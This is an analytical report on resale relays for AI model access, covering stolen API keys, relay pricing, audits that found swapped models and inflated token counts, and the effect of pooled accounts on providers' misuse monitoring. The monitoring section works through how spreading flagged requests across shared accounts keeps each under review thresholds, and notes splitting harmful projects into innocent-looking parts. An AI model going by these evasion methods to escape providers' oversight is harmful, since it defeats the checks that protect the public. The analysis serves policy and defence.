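Browsers and websites can make stolen sessions less useful by tying a login to a particular device, so that a copied session code doesn't work anywhere else. Chrome began to support this on Windows in 2026, but each website has to adopt it too. Tying logins to devices wouldn't protect API keys, which customers still have to store safely.

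### Who pays for the loss

When a thief uses a stolen key, the provider normally bills the customer. *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another post on Google's forum, is from a customer billed $6,909. According to the post, Google's support team said that any usage not caused by Google's own error generally counted as "valid usage". The firm with the $82,314 bill also asked for help, but Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reported that Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

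Customers decide where to keep their keys, which is a good argument for making them responsible, but they can't reasonably be expected to keep a key secret if the provider has said it doesn't need to be. Google told The Register that most incidents happen because customers' credentials have leaked, for example through published code. Some of those customers had followed Google's own advice. Malwarebytes' *Public Google API keys can be used to expose Gemini AI data* explains that Google used to treat keys for services such as Maps as safe to publish. Some of those keys later gave access to Gemini, and researchers found about 2,800 of them in public code.

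Charging the victim also weakens the provider's incentive to stop a theft. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that Anthropic spends roughly an eighth of the list price to supply usage. At that ratio, $72,000 of stolen usage costs the provider about $9,000 in computing. The provider makes about $63,000 if the victim pays in full and loses about $9,000 if it gives a full refund. It still has other reasons to stop thefts, because they can anger customers and bring bad publicity, and a small firm may be unable to pay the bill.

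The provider bears the loss from stolen cards and disputed payments, so its incentives are different. This may help explain why OpenAI automatically limits how much credit an account can hold but leaves customers to turn on a hard spending limit themselves.

If providers refunded every theft, customers would have less reason to protect their keys, and a dishonest one could use $10,000 worth of tokens and then report a theft. A fairer rule would make customers pay for stolen usage up to a limit they had set and providers pay for anything beyond it. In the example with $1,000 left, the customer would lose $1,000 and the provider would absorb the last $250, which would cost it about $30 in computing. Customers would then have a reason to set low limits, and providers would have a reason to enforce them quickly.

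Cloud companies have accepted some of this risk before. Fortune (2023) reported that Google Cloud had introduced financial protection against attackers who hijack accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which also leaves the victims with large computing bills.

METR's case shows that when a developer gives free credit, the customer who could prevent a key's theft may not bear the loss. METR held the key and could have guarded it better, but the model's developer bore the cost of the stolen usage. The developer could have limited its loss by offering a cap on the key, but it didn't. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

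## Examining the resale market and what buyers receive

The same resale market sells access that comes from spare subscription allowances, free credit and stolen keys, and a buyer usually can't tell which of these a request uses. The best-documented part of the market serves developers in China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models.

### How access reaches the buyer

Qian described the supply chain in May 2026. Merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other businesses sell them the phone numbers and payment cards needed for sign-up checks. Relay operators buy the accounts, forward customers' requests through them, and replace any that a provider bans. Some customers are secondary resellers, who buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The other customers use the models themselves. They include students, professors,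 hobbyists, companies that route internal work through a relay, and firms that build the access into their own products.

Almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most of the people in it never deal with one another, so a new relay can quickly replace a banned one, and a relay whose merchant disappears can buy from another merchant. New operators don't need to write their own software. Zhang and colleagues found in *Real Money, Fake Models* that 11 of the 17 unofficial services they identified ran on open-source programs for pooling and redistributing access. To hurt every relay at once, a provider would have to raise the price of something they all need, such as accounts that pass its checks.

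Individual relays are much less durable than the market. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper, though the researchers didn't establish why.

Secondary resellers also complicate the earlier break-even calculations, because users may pay much more than the relay receives. If a reseller buys at 10% of list price and sells at 30%, the relay earns only the 10%. In the example of a $200 subscription with $3,000 worth of usage, an account then has to last 20 days to recover the fee, instead of the seven days calculated from the retail price. A provider that sees its models on sale at 30% of list price may therefore overestimate how hard it would be to put the relay out of business.

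### What relays charge

Relays in China usually charge 10% to 30% of list price, and a common rate is 1 yuan for each dollar's worth of tokens, according to Qian. That is about 14% of list price at roughly seven yuan to the dollar. Some relays charge as little as 5%.

In a June 2026 investigation for Vectoral, a company that tracks relays, Matt Lenhard found a much lower price. One operator's price-comparison site listed a package of Anthropic usage worth $3,333 for 425 yuan. Lenhard described this as about $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, but that figure confuses the two currencies and reverses the ratio. Dividing 425 by 3,333 gives 0.13 yuan, or just under two cents, for each dollar's worth of usage. The package cost about 2% of list price, so each dollar spent bought about $55 worth of tokens.

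A relay would struggle to supply usage at that price from subscriptions. SemiAnalysis estimates that a $200 Anthropic plan provides up to $8,000 worth of usage a month, so even a fully used plan costs 2.5% of list price. Selling all of that usage at 2% of list price would bring in $160 and lose $40, before other costs. The operator must have a cheaper source, earn money in some other way, or expect customers to leave much of their balance unspent. The package might also have been bait. Lenhard found an advertised price, which doesn't show that anyone received $3,333 worth of Claude.

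Lenhard also reports that the ten busiest relays Vectoral tracks receive a combined 3.6 million website visits a month. If a typical customer visits 20 times a month to check a balance or add money, these relays would have 180,000 customers, but the true number could be several times higher or lower. The market has affiliate programmes, and one relay directory runs a daily lottery for API keys.

Much of this evidence comes from people in the trade. According to Willison, Lenhard's article relied mainly on a single thread on a Chinese-language forum. Qian drew partly on informal conversations and public discussions. These sources are good for learning how relays work, but they can't establish how much each kind of supply contributes.

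### Three reported sources of profit

Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" because a relay can reportedly profit from the same request in three ways. The first is by reselling access it got cheaply through the subscriptions, credits and stolen accounts described earlier. Qian couldn't determine how much of this access comes from stolen or fraudulent cards.

The second is giving customers less than they paid for. A relay can substitute a weaker model and label its answers with the name of the model the customer chose. This can be profitable even if the relay pays list price for every token. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, so a relay that sold Sol as Astra at half of Astra's price would double its money. Closing the gap between subscription and per-token prices would not prevent this.

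A relay can also charge for more tokens. This may be accidental in some cases, because a relay that keeps moving a customer between accounts loses the cached text. The earlier coding session costs $4.00 at list price with the cache and $19.60 without it. A relay that charges 20% of list price would bill $3.92 for the uncached session, so a customer who expected to save 80% would save 2%. Other relays may inflate the count deliberately, and customers can't easily tell the difference.

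The third reported source of profit, selling customers' logs, is unverified, though a relay could keep them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a service that sits between a coding agent and a model provider sees the prompts, the results from the agent's tools and any login credentials in the traffic. Qian explains that such logs might be valuable for training another model because they contain real engineering problems, the surrounding code and answers that a programmer has checked.

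The claim is plausible because the relay that lost $40 on $8,000 worth of usage would need only half a cent of log revenue per dollar of usage to break even. But that doesn't show that anybody pays for the logs. Qian found several public datasets of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.6 with no clear source, which could have come from relays or from people who collected the answers themselves. Some Chinese developers take the risk seriously enough to build their own relays.

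Researchers could test the claim by sending distinctive, invented code through a relay and then searching for it in datasets on sale. If they found it, they would know that someone in the chain had kept the request, although with several intermediaries they might not know who. A failed search would prove little, because a buyer could use the data privately.

### An audit of relays that researchers use

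Customers' suspicions about weaker models are easier to test than their suspicions about logs. Zhang and colleagues started with the published code for papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used an unofficial service. The team searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until it found no new ones. The team identified the 17 services this way. They appeared in 187 papers, 116 of which were accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

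The sample favours services popular with academics who publish their code, so it could easily miss a relay that sells mostly to companies or hobbyists.

The researchers tested three of the more popular services between September and December 2025. They requested eight models from each, for 24 combinations of service and model. To check a model's identity, they asked it a set of questions and compared the answers with those of 60 known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most closely resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. When the researchers tried the method on models they ran themselves, it wrongly reported a mismatch 3% of the time. At that rate, they would expect fewer than one false alarm in 24 checks, though that trial covered only three of the eight advertised models.

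In four of the 11 cases, customers may not have been short-changed, because the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one they requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These may be errors in the test, or the relay may have used whatever access it had. Two other cases look much worse, because answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One of the two relays charged OpenAI's full list price for them.

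On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three relays. Qian cites this as an example of model swapping, but the model passed the identity test at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays served the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money. If so, a customer can receive the right model and still get wrong answers to most of the questions on an exam like this one.

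Relays can also distort safety research. The team used a known method of bypassing safeguards to try to get harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, the official model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the relays' answers scored about 0.67. A researcher using one of those relays would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

### An audit of 20 relays

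In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more services and newer models. In October 2026 they bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 third-party services, ten charging less than list price and ten charging the same or more. They didn't sort the services by whether the providers had authorised them, so some may be legitimate businesses.

For each model, the team chose 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through each relay and compared the results with fresh answers from the official API. They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten because their accuracy differed from that of at least one official model. The largest difference was at a cheap relay where 41% of Opus 5's answers were right, compared with 100%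 through the official API.

If price made no difference, a gap of seven to two or larger would still turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence that price matters, and it is weaker still because the team expanded the study after early tests of four cheap relays. Among the first 11 services, they flagged all six cheap ones and none of the other five. Among the nine they added later, they flagged one of four cheap services and two of five others. These numbers are tiny, but there is no sign among the later services that paying more gets a buyer a better relay.

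The sample also wasn't random. The researchers found relays through chatbots' recommendations, community lists and web searches, then excluded any that lacked an English website, didn't accept a credit card or PayPal, or required a deposit above $15. Those rules leave out much of the Chinese market that Qian described, where the quality could be better or worse.

A flagged service may not have substituted another model. One service that charged list price seemed to wrap each request in instructions for a coding assistant, which could have changed the answers. The test can also miss substitution. In a simulation, a relay that secretly sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna, a cheaper model from OpenAI, escaped detection 96% of the time.

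Quality also changes over time. When the team repeated its tests 11 to 18 days later, six services showed problems again, while others showed problems in only one of the two rounds. One service that charged list price matched Astra in the first round but was 25 percentage points less accurate in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2026 Super Bowl hadn't happened yet, as an older model might. A buyer who tests a relay once, before signing up, can't rely on the result for long.

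The token counts are more worrying because they directly affect the bill. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question, OpenAI counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted more than 4,400. The relays might have added hidden instructions to the requests or changed the token count.

The researchers could check the surplus against an actual bill at only one of the five relays, and customers there did pay for it. Cached input made up about 11 cents of that relay's 40-cent bill for the Astra tests. If all of it was surplus, it raised the cost by about 40%. A fixed addition of 4,200 tokens would matter far less to someone who sends long documents, so people who ask short questions lose the most.

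Four relays also returned requests to use a tool after the customer had switched tools off, although none did so in the second round. The team found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers about programming. But the questions were harmless and asked separately, and a dishonest relay might wait for a coding agent with valuable credentials before adding anything malicious.

In another audit with similar results, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial services and found models silently substituted and prices that differed from those announced. They also checked whether a model remembered what a user had said earlier in a 25-turn conversation. Some services did worse than expected, which could happen if a relay drops old messages to save on input tokens.

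Buyers could do more checking themselves. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes an audit that repeatedly asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number, and compares its pattern of answers with that of the official version. An audit of 250 requests costs an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents. But a change in settings can make an honest relay fail, and a dishonest one might recognise the questions and answer them with the real model. Someone also has to collect the official answers first, which is difficult for a buyer who uses a relay because the provider doesn't serve their country.

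### Why people buy from relays

How much a provider can achieve by changing its prices depends on how many buyers want a discount and how many want anonymity or access that a provider or payment system denies them.

Many buyers care about cost. Community lists rank relays by price, and Lenhard names getting cheap tokens as one of the three main uses, along with getting around regional restrictions and collecting data for distillation. Qian adds that Chinese labs, universities and independent developers are short of capital.

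However, low prices alone don't prove that buyers came for a discount, because resale prices reflect the cost of supply more than what buyers want. If an account costs a relay operator 7% of list price, competition between relays will push the resale price towards 7% even if every customer would have paid in full.

Blocked access is a strong motive for buyers in China. Anthropic doesn't serve the country, and registering an account elsewhere takes a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. Since September 2025, the company has also refused customers anywhere that are more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions. A relay bypasses all these restrictions and accepts yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

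The prices that Zhang and colleagues recorded support this explanation. In 12 of their 24 cases, the relay charged list price or more. One relay charged 9% above list price for all six of the OpenAI and Google models. A researcher who could buy from those companies directly would have had little financial reason to use that relay.

Still, blocked access can't explain every expensive relay. The ten services in Wu and colleagues' audit that charged list price or more were open to customers in the United States, who could have bought the same models directly. Some customers probably want one account and one bill for many companies' models. One of Zhang's relays charged about five times the list price for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that sells directly to customers in China. Buyers may not have known the official price, or the relay may have had no buyers.

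The evidence about anonymity is the weakest. Every buyer gets some anonymity from the provider, whether they want it or not. Only three of Zhang's 17 services accepted cryptocurrency. Most took Alipay or WeChat, which normally tie a payment to a verified name, so their customers weren't hiding their identity from the relay. But Zhang sampled services used in published research, which is a poor way to find buyers with something to hide, and many of the relays Okta described did accept cryptocurrency.

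To separate the motives, researchers would need to see how customers respond when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Buyers who want a discount | Buyers without official access | Buyers who want anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider cuts its list price to what relays charge | Leave the relay | Stay | Stay |
| Provider opens a country and accepts local payments at full list price | Stay | Leave the relay | Stay |
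| Relay starts to verify customers' names | Stay | Stay | Leave the relay |

Real buyers will often fit more than one of these columns. A student in China may lack both official access and the money to pay list price, and would keep using a relay until both problems were solved. Someone collecting answers for distillation may want low prices because they need so many answers, and anonymity because providers forbid distillation.

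Providers have some of the data for such a comparison, since they know when they changed a price or made their service available in a new country, but they can't see the relay's customers. A relay's records, if a court seized them, would show where customers lived and whether they left when the price rose. Payment companies may hold similar information.

A simpler start would be to count relay customers in countries where providers already sell directly, because a regional block can't be their reason for using a relay. But location data can mislead. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, which Qian links to access from China. Some of those users may pay Anthropic's normal price and connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in Singapore. Others may be customers of relays whose servers are in Singapore. Anthropic can't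 distinguish either group from people who live there by network address alone.

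## Assessing what shared and resold accounts do to monitoring

A relay's customers can't be sure which model is answering them. The relay also keeps the provider from seeing who sent each request. Some of the provider's monitoring works without that information, but much of it doesn't.

### What the provider can still see

The provider still receives the text of every request that a relay forwards, so classifiers that score single requests work as usual. Programs that use the API normally resend the earlier messages with each request, so these classifiers can also score much of the conversation, even if the relay has switched the customer to another account partway through. But the provider can no longer link that conversation to the same person's other requests.

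A relay operator chooses which of its customers' requests to forward, but the provider still runs its own model and can apply its classifiers to any request it receives. Qian therefore overstates the operator's role in arguing that the operator, rather than the provider, controls how the model runs for those customers.

Accounts with special permissions are an exception. If Anthropic has loosened its safeguards for a security team and the team shares or sells access, the looser safeguards apply to everyone who uses the account, so even the check on each request is weaker.

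The table compares what a provider can learn from three kinds of account.

| Source of information or control | One person | Friends sharing a login | Relay with an account pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on each request | Works | Works | Works |
| Request history | One person's | Several people's, mixed | Fragments of many people's |
| Location | Usually the user's | Usually the users' | Usually the relay's |
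| Attribution | To the user | To the holder, who knows the others | To whoever registered the account |
| Ban | Removes the user | Removes the whole group | Removes an account the relay can replace |

A ban deters people who would lose something by it. Subscribers with their own $200 plan lose access they have paid for and need a new identity to return. A relay's customer loses nothing and may not notice the ban, because the relay switches to another account.

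A relay operator loses the account when it is banned, and so has a reason to drop customers whose requests lead to bans. There is no public evidence of how often relays do this, and the group in Microsoft's lawsuit allegedly helped its users get around content filters instead. Friends who share a password are more likely to police themselves, since they know one another and would all lose the account.

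### How pooling dilutes warning signs

Suppose a provider reviews any account that collects five flagged requests in a month. If one person sends 20 requests from one account and the classifiers flag them all, the fifth triggers a review. If the same 20 are spread evenly over ten accounts, the classifiers still flag them all, but each account has only two flags, so the provider reviews none of the accounts.

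An even spread is the worst case for the provider. If the 20 requests were distributed randomly across the ten accounts, at least one account would receive five or more about 40% of the time. Even then, the reviewer would see only part of what the person had done, and a ban would leave most of the accounts in the pool open.

Reviewing accounts after two flags instead of five would subject many more honest customers to review, because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, and 100,000 honest customers each send 1,000 requests a month. About 370 of these customers would face a review with a threshold of five flags, compared with about 26,000 with a threshold of two.

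Sharing an account also hides misuse from a provider that looks at the rate of flagged requests instead of the number. A person who sends 200 requests, five of them flagged, has a rate of 2.5%. If 50 people share one account and each sends 200 requests, the same five flags are among 10,000 requests, a rate of 0.05%. A provider that reviews accounts above 1% would review the first account but not the second. If the provider does find and ban the shared account, the other 49 people lose access too.

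A threshold of five flags would catch the shared account, but it would also catch harmless shared accounts. At one false flag per 1,000 requests, 50 harmless users would produce about ten false flags between them. A reviewer might still notice that five flagged requests belong together because they cover the same subject, so sharing makes review slower and less certain but not useless.

A relay can dilute both measures at once. If 500 customers share ten accounts, again sending 200 requests each, one person's 20 flagged requests average two per account, out of 10,000 requests on each. Neither rule would detect that, so the provider has to look for something the accounts have in common.

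### Anthropic's account of distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public account of large-scale pooled access. The company said in February that three Chinese AI labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also described a relay network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

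These numbers average roughly 670 exchanges per account. The Cursor customer whose account averaged a request every 90 seconds would have made that many requests in about 17 hours. Anthropic didn't say how long the accounts were active, but over 30 days, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, which is normal for someone who uses a chatbot at work.

A cheap subscription's allowance probably wouldn't have stopped such an account either. Even if each exchange cost 20 cents at list price, 670 exchanges would come to $134. SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic's $200 plan implies that the $20 plan, with a tenth of the allowance, could supply about $800 of usage a month.

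Anthropic could have slowed the campaigns through usage limits alone only by setting them too low for honest customers to accept. A lifetime cap of 100 exchanges per account would have raised the number of accounts needed from 24,000 to 160,000. The extra 136,000 accounts would cost $136,000 at $1 per identity, which a well-funded lab might gladly pay, or about $4.1 million at $30 per identity.

The average number of exchanges per account differed widely between labs, however. Anthropic said Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. Assuming Anthropic counted no account twice, the accounts it linked to the other two labs averaged about 560. A limit might therefore have affected Moonshot's accounts long before the others. The figures may understate how busy the accounts were, because they leave out any requests from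 a relay's unrelated customers.

A later campaign averaged more exchanges per account. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April. That is about 1,160 per account, or fewer than 20 a day if the accounts were active for two months.

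By September, Anthropic had named seven labs and raised its figure for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a Hacker News article. The September disclosure covered activity that Anthropic had disrupted since December 2025, so a longer period may explain some of the fivefold increase. Anthropic may also have found exchanges it had missed in June, in which case its earlier count was far too low.

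All these figures and attributions are Anthropic's own. The company says it identified the labs with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But the February post includes none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since the labs are its competitors and it uses the campaigns in the post to argue for export controls it already supported.

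Qian disputes part of the interpretation. She argues that Anthropic and an April 2026 White House memo both treat relays as something a few labs designed for distillation, when they mostly serve students, hobbyists and ordinary developers. A lab may be just one more customer. Her view doesn't contradict Anthropic's numbers, and Anthropic says that one network carried unrelated traffic. But her view does imply that some of the accounts would probably exist even if no lab wanted to copy Claude.

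### Why the campaigns came to light

Anthropic detected the campaigns, which also shows that pools don't make their users invisible. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times. An operator who runs thousands of accounts has to automate and pay for them, which tends to create similarities that thousands of unrelated users wouldn't have.

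Patterns in the requests also exposed the labs. A prompt that asks Claude to act as a careful data analyst looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic describes variations of such a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, a coordinated switch that ordinary customers don't make.

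This is good evidence that a provider can find large pools, but weaker evidence about pools in general, because nobody can count the campaigns that Anthropic missed. Distillation is also unusually easy to notice because it needs a huge number of similar answers. Someone who wants help with one cyberattack may need only a few dozen answers, all different, and could get them from a relay whose other customers are writing homework and fixing websites. Qian makes a similar point about harmful projects split into innocent-looking parts.

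Detection may also get harder if labs stop sending the requests themselves. ClawBeat reports Anthropic's claim that some of the seven labs bought users' transcripts from resellers. If Anthropic is right, there are buyers for relay customers' logs, which Qian couldn't confirm in May. The requests in those logs would come from real people working on their own problems, so a search for repetitive prompts wouldn't find them. Anthropic could still find the relay through its accounts, but not the lab that bought the transcripts.

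Pools can also span several companies. Anthropic says relay networks spread their requests across its own API and third-party cloud platforms. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the cloud company processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and on one of the two ways to buy Claude through Google Cloud. A pool of 3,000 accounts might therefore look like three pools of 1,000, each visible to a different company. Amazon's $100 credits for new cloud customers make this more likely by giving resellers a reason to open accounts there. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of abuse with cloud providers and other labs, which should help if the companies do it quickly.

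### Comparing accounts with Clio

Providers need tools that look across accounts to find such patterns. *Clio* (2024) describes one that Anthropic built. Clio has a language model summarise conversations without private details, then groups similar conversations and describes each group. Staff can then see what people use Claude for without deciding in advance what to search for.

In September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to influence search engines. Their prompts had similar structures, though each conversation would have looked ordinary on its own. Anthropic banned the accounts. Linking accounts in this way lets a provider ban a whole pool at once.

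Clio can also improve the classifiers that check single requests. *Clio* reports that the tool helped staff find subjects on which these classifiers flagged too much or too little. This matters for pooled accounts because pooling affects the classifiers less than any other part of monitoring.

Clio's published results show little about how well it would find a relay. They leave out Team, Enterprise and all API customers, and API accounts are one of the main kinds of account that relays use. *Clio* explains that the researchers left these customers out because they wanted to study individual use. When Anthropic described the system, it was still connecting Clio to its enforcement work. Anthropic has since built separate tools to find distillation in API traffic and coordinated activity across accounts, but it hasn't published their error rates.

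Clio also groups conversations by what they have in common, so it works best when a pool's customers make similar requests. If a relay's 500 customers ask about 500 different subjects, their conversations look like those of 500 ordinary people. The provider then has to rely on payments, timing and technical details, which Clio wasn't designed to compare.

### Privacy and mistaken links

To find a few pools, a provider has to analyse the conversations of millions of people who aren't in them. Anthropic limits this analysis differently for general research and safety work. In general research, Clio hides groups below a minimum size and gives employees no access to the original conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. Those limits would defeat the purpose of safety work, so a Trust and Safety team can trace a suspicious group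 to the accounts in it. Anthropic says it restricts this access to staff who need it.

The minimum size protects the privacy of someone who asks Claude about their rare illness, but it also weakens detection because it would hide five people who ask about the same rare poison.

Legitimate accounts can also have a lot in common. When 300 students open accounts for a course, they may use the same network, pay with the university's card and paste in the same exercise at the same time. DeepSeek's accounts were identified by this kind of overlap in payment, timing and content.

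Even an accurate tool would wrongly flag many such people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to pools. A tool that finds 90% of the pooled accounts and wrongly links 0.5% of the others would flag 18,000 pooled accounts and 49,900 others, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would be mistakes. If the tool wrongly linked only 0.05% of the others, about a fifth of the flagged accounts would be mistakes. A provider that uses such links to decide which accounts to review will do much less harm than one that automatically bans the linked accounts.

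Anthropic's attempt to detect relays through Claude Code had a different drawback. In mid-2026, an independent developer found a hidden function in the program that turned the line stating the date into a marker. Malwarebytes explains that the marker depended on the computer's time zone and the address to which it sent requests. Relays hide a customer's network address, but Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, so it could include the marker in the text that the relay forwarded.

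An Anthropic developer confirmed what the code did. The code was meant to find out whether users were connecting to particular AI labs in China, according to the news site it-daily. Okta reported that Anthropic had developed other detection methods and would remove the code.

A time zone is weak evidence on its own, because China shares one with Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia. Sending requests through a company's own server is also weak evidence, because many companies do this to control costs. The two together are more informative than either alone, but some honest customers fit both.

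The secrecy probably did more damage than the false matches. Malwarebytes pointed out that developers give coding assistants access to their files and terminals, so they need to know what the software does. They might expect it to report some usage data, but not to hide a message in their requests. Anthropic could have disclosed the check. That would have shown relay operators what to remove, but they learned about it anyway, as did honest customers.

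### Whether paying more buys less monitoring

Some customers get less monitoring by agreement. Under zero data retention, a provider deletes prompts and answers once it has replied. Classifiers still check each request, but the provider can't later compare conversations.

Individuals can't buy zero retention from Anthropic. Its current terms exclude the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, so even a subscriber who pays $200 a month can't get it. Organisations have to ask the sales team, and zero retention covers mainly the API and, through a separate arrangement for some Enterprise customers, Claude Code.

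OpenAI has a similar rule for its API. By default, it keeps records for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention or for a milder option called Modified Abuse Monitoring. The milder option leaves prompts and answers out of those records but still allows features that need storage. Customers who use either option are responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

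Neither company's terms list a fee for these arrangements. The closest published price is OpenAI's 10% surcharge on newer models for customers who choose the region where their data stays. Customers who choose a region outside the United States must also have approved monitoring controls, so many who pay the surcharge will have those controls too, but the surcharge is for the location.

Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep for up to two years any conversations its automated systems flag, and it also keeps the classifiers' results, according to its help pages. A provider could therefore still count flags on an account after deleting its prompts, but it couldn't search those prompts for requests that had seemed harmless at the time.

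Anthropic decided that this wasn't enough for its strongest models. Since June 2026, it has required 30 days of retention for Fable and Mythos, even from most organisations with a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. A provider that can compare the requests can easily recognise this. Employees can't read the retained conversations by default, and when one of a small group of reviewers does, the system records the access in a log that the reviewer can't change.

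Many banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept. OpenAI took the opportunity to promise to keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this promise with Anthropic's logging requirement. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a compromise in which the customer stores the conversations and the provider's software searches them for misuse.

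Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic opened its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as a public beta in November. OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. The table compares both with the usual terms.

| Arrangement | Who can get it | Who holds the conversations | What happens when software flags misuse |
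|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro, Max, Ultra | Individuals | Anthropic | Anthropic can review it |
| Claude API, zero retention | Approved organisations, usually without Fable | Nobody, unless flagged | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Eligible organisations | The customer | The customer gets an alert and investigates |
| OpenAI API, default | API customers | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI can use its records to enforce its rules |
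| OpenAI zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Approved customers | The customer | The customer gets a full alert, and OpenAI learns the type and severity |

With these systems, nobody at the provider reviews the traffic, but software can compare requests with one another, so there is more monitoring than under ordinary zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, its software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. Anthropic doesn't charge for the software, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. While Anthropic was building the system, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. During that period, some of its largest customers were monitored less than free users of a weaker model.

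If a bank employee misuses Claude, the bank can usually identify the person from its own records.

The arrangement is riskier when someone steals the bank's key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used one stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain in that time. Under plain zero retention, the provider has no earlier requests to compare with the thief's. The new systems should do better, because they compare requests over time and send the alert straight to the victim.

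An alert that goes only to the customer reaches the wrong person if the customer is itself reselling access. Anthropic's announcement says that the customer's own staff take over after a flag and doesn't mention any notice to Anthropic. OpenAI's design is safer on this point. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI can use the limited signal it receives to decide whether to act against an account, and that the customer can appeal by sharing more information.

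OpenAI's current terms also let it withdraw zero retention for a model from a particular customer, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It can then keep flagged conversations and have employees read them. The advance notice would warn a reseller who had obtained zero retention under a false description, but it would also warn an honest company that needed time to move confidential work elsewhere.

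## Choosing a pricing design that keeps users accountable

Providers give zero-retention agreements to organisations they have already approved. Most other customers pick a plan from a price list, and the plan's design affects how much the provider can learn about who is using it. Three questions help to judge a design: is reselling access still profitable, does each account belong to one person or organisation that can be held responsible, and how much does the design burden honest users?

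### Flat plans with hard caps

SemiAnalysis estimates that a relay reselling Anthropic's $200 plan breaks even by charging 2.5% of list price, and that most relays charge several times as much. If accounts last 15 days and relays charge 30% of list price, Anthropic would have to cap each account's usage at about $1,333 a month, measured at list price, to remove the profit.

Competition pushes providers to raise their usage caps. In late October 2026, OpenAI doubled the allowances on its $100, $200 and $500 plans, according to 凤凰网's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). If SemiAnalysis's $14,000 estimate for OpenAI's $200 plan dates from before the change, a reseller could now break even by charging about 0.7% of list price. A provider that lowers its caps when its competitors don't may lose its best customers as well as the resellers.

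A flat fee also does little to discourage account sharing. Anthropic says its advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", but a subscriber who lends out a login pays nothing extra unless the account reaches its cap.

### Included usage equal to the fee

GitHub gives customers $10 of credit for $10. This removes most of the incentive to resell or share an account, so each account is more likely to have one user. GitHub said that charging by use also reduced its need to restrict heavy users, which helps some honest customers.

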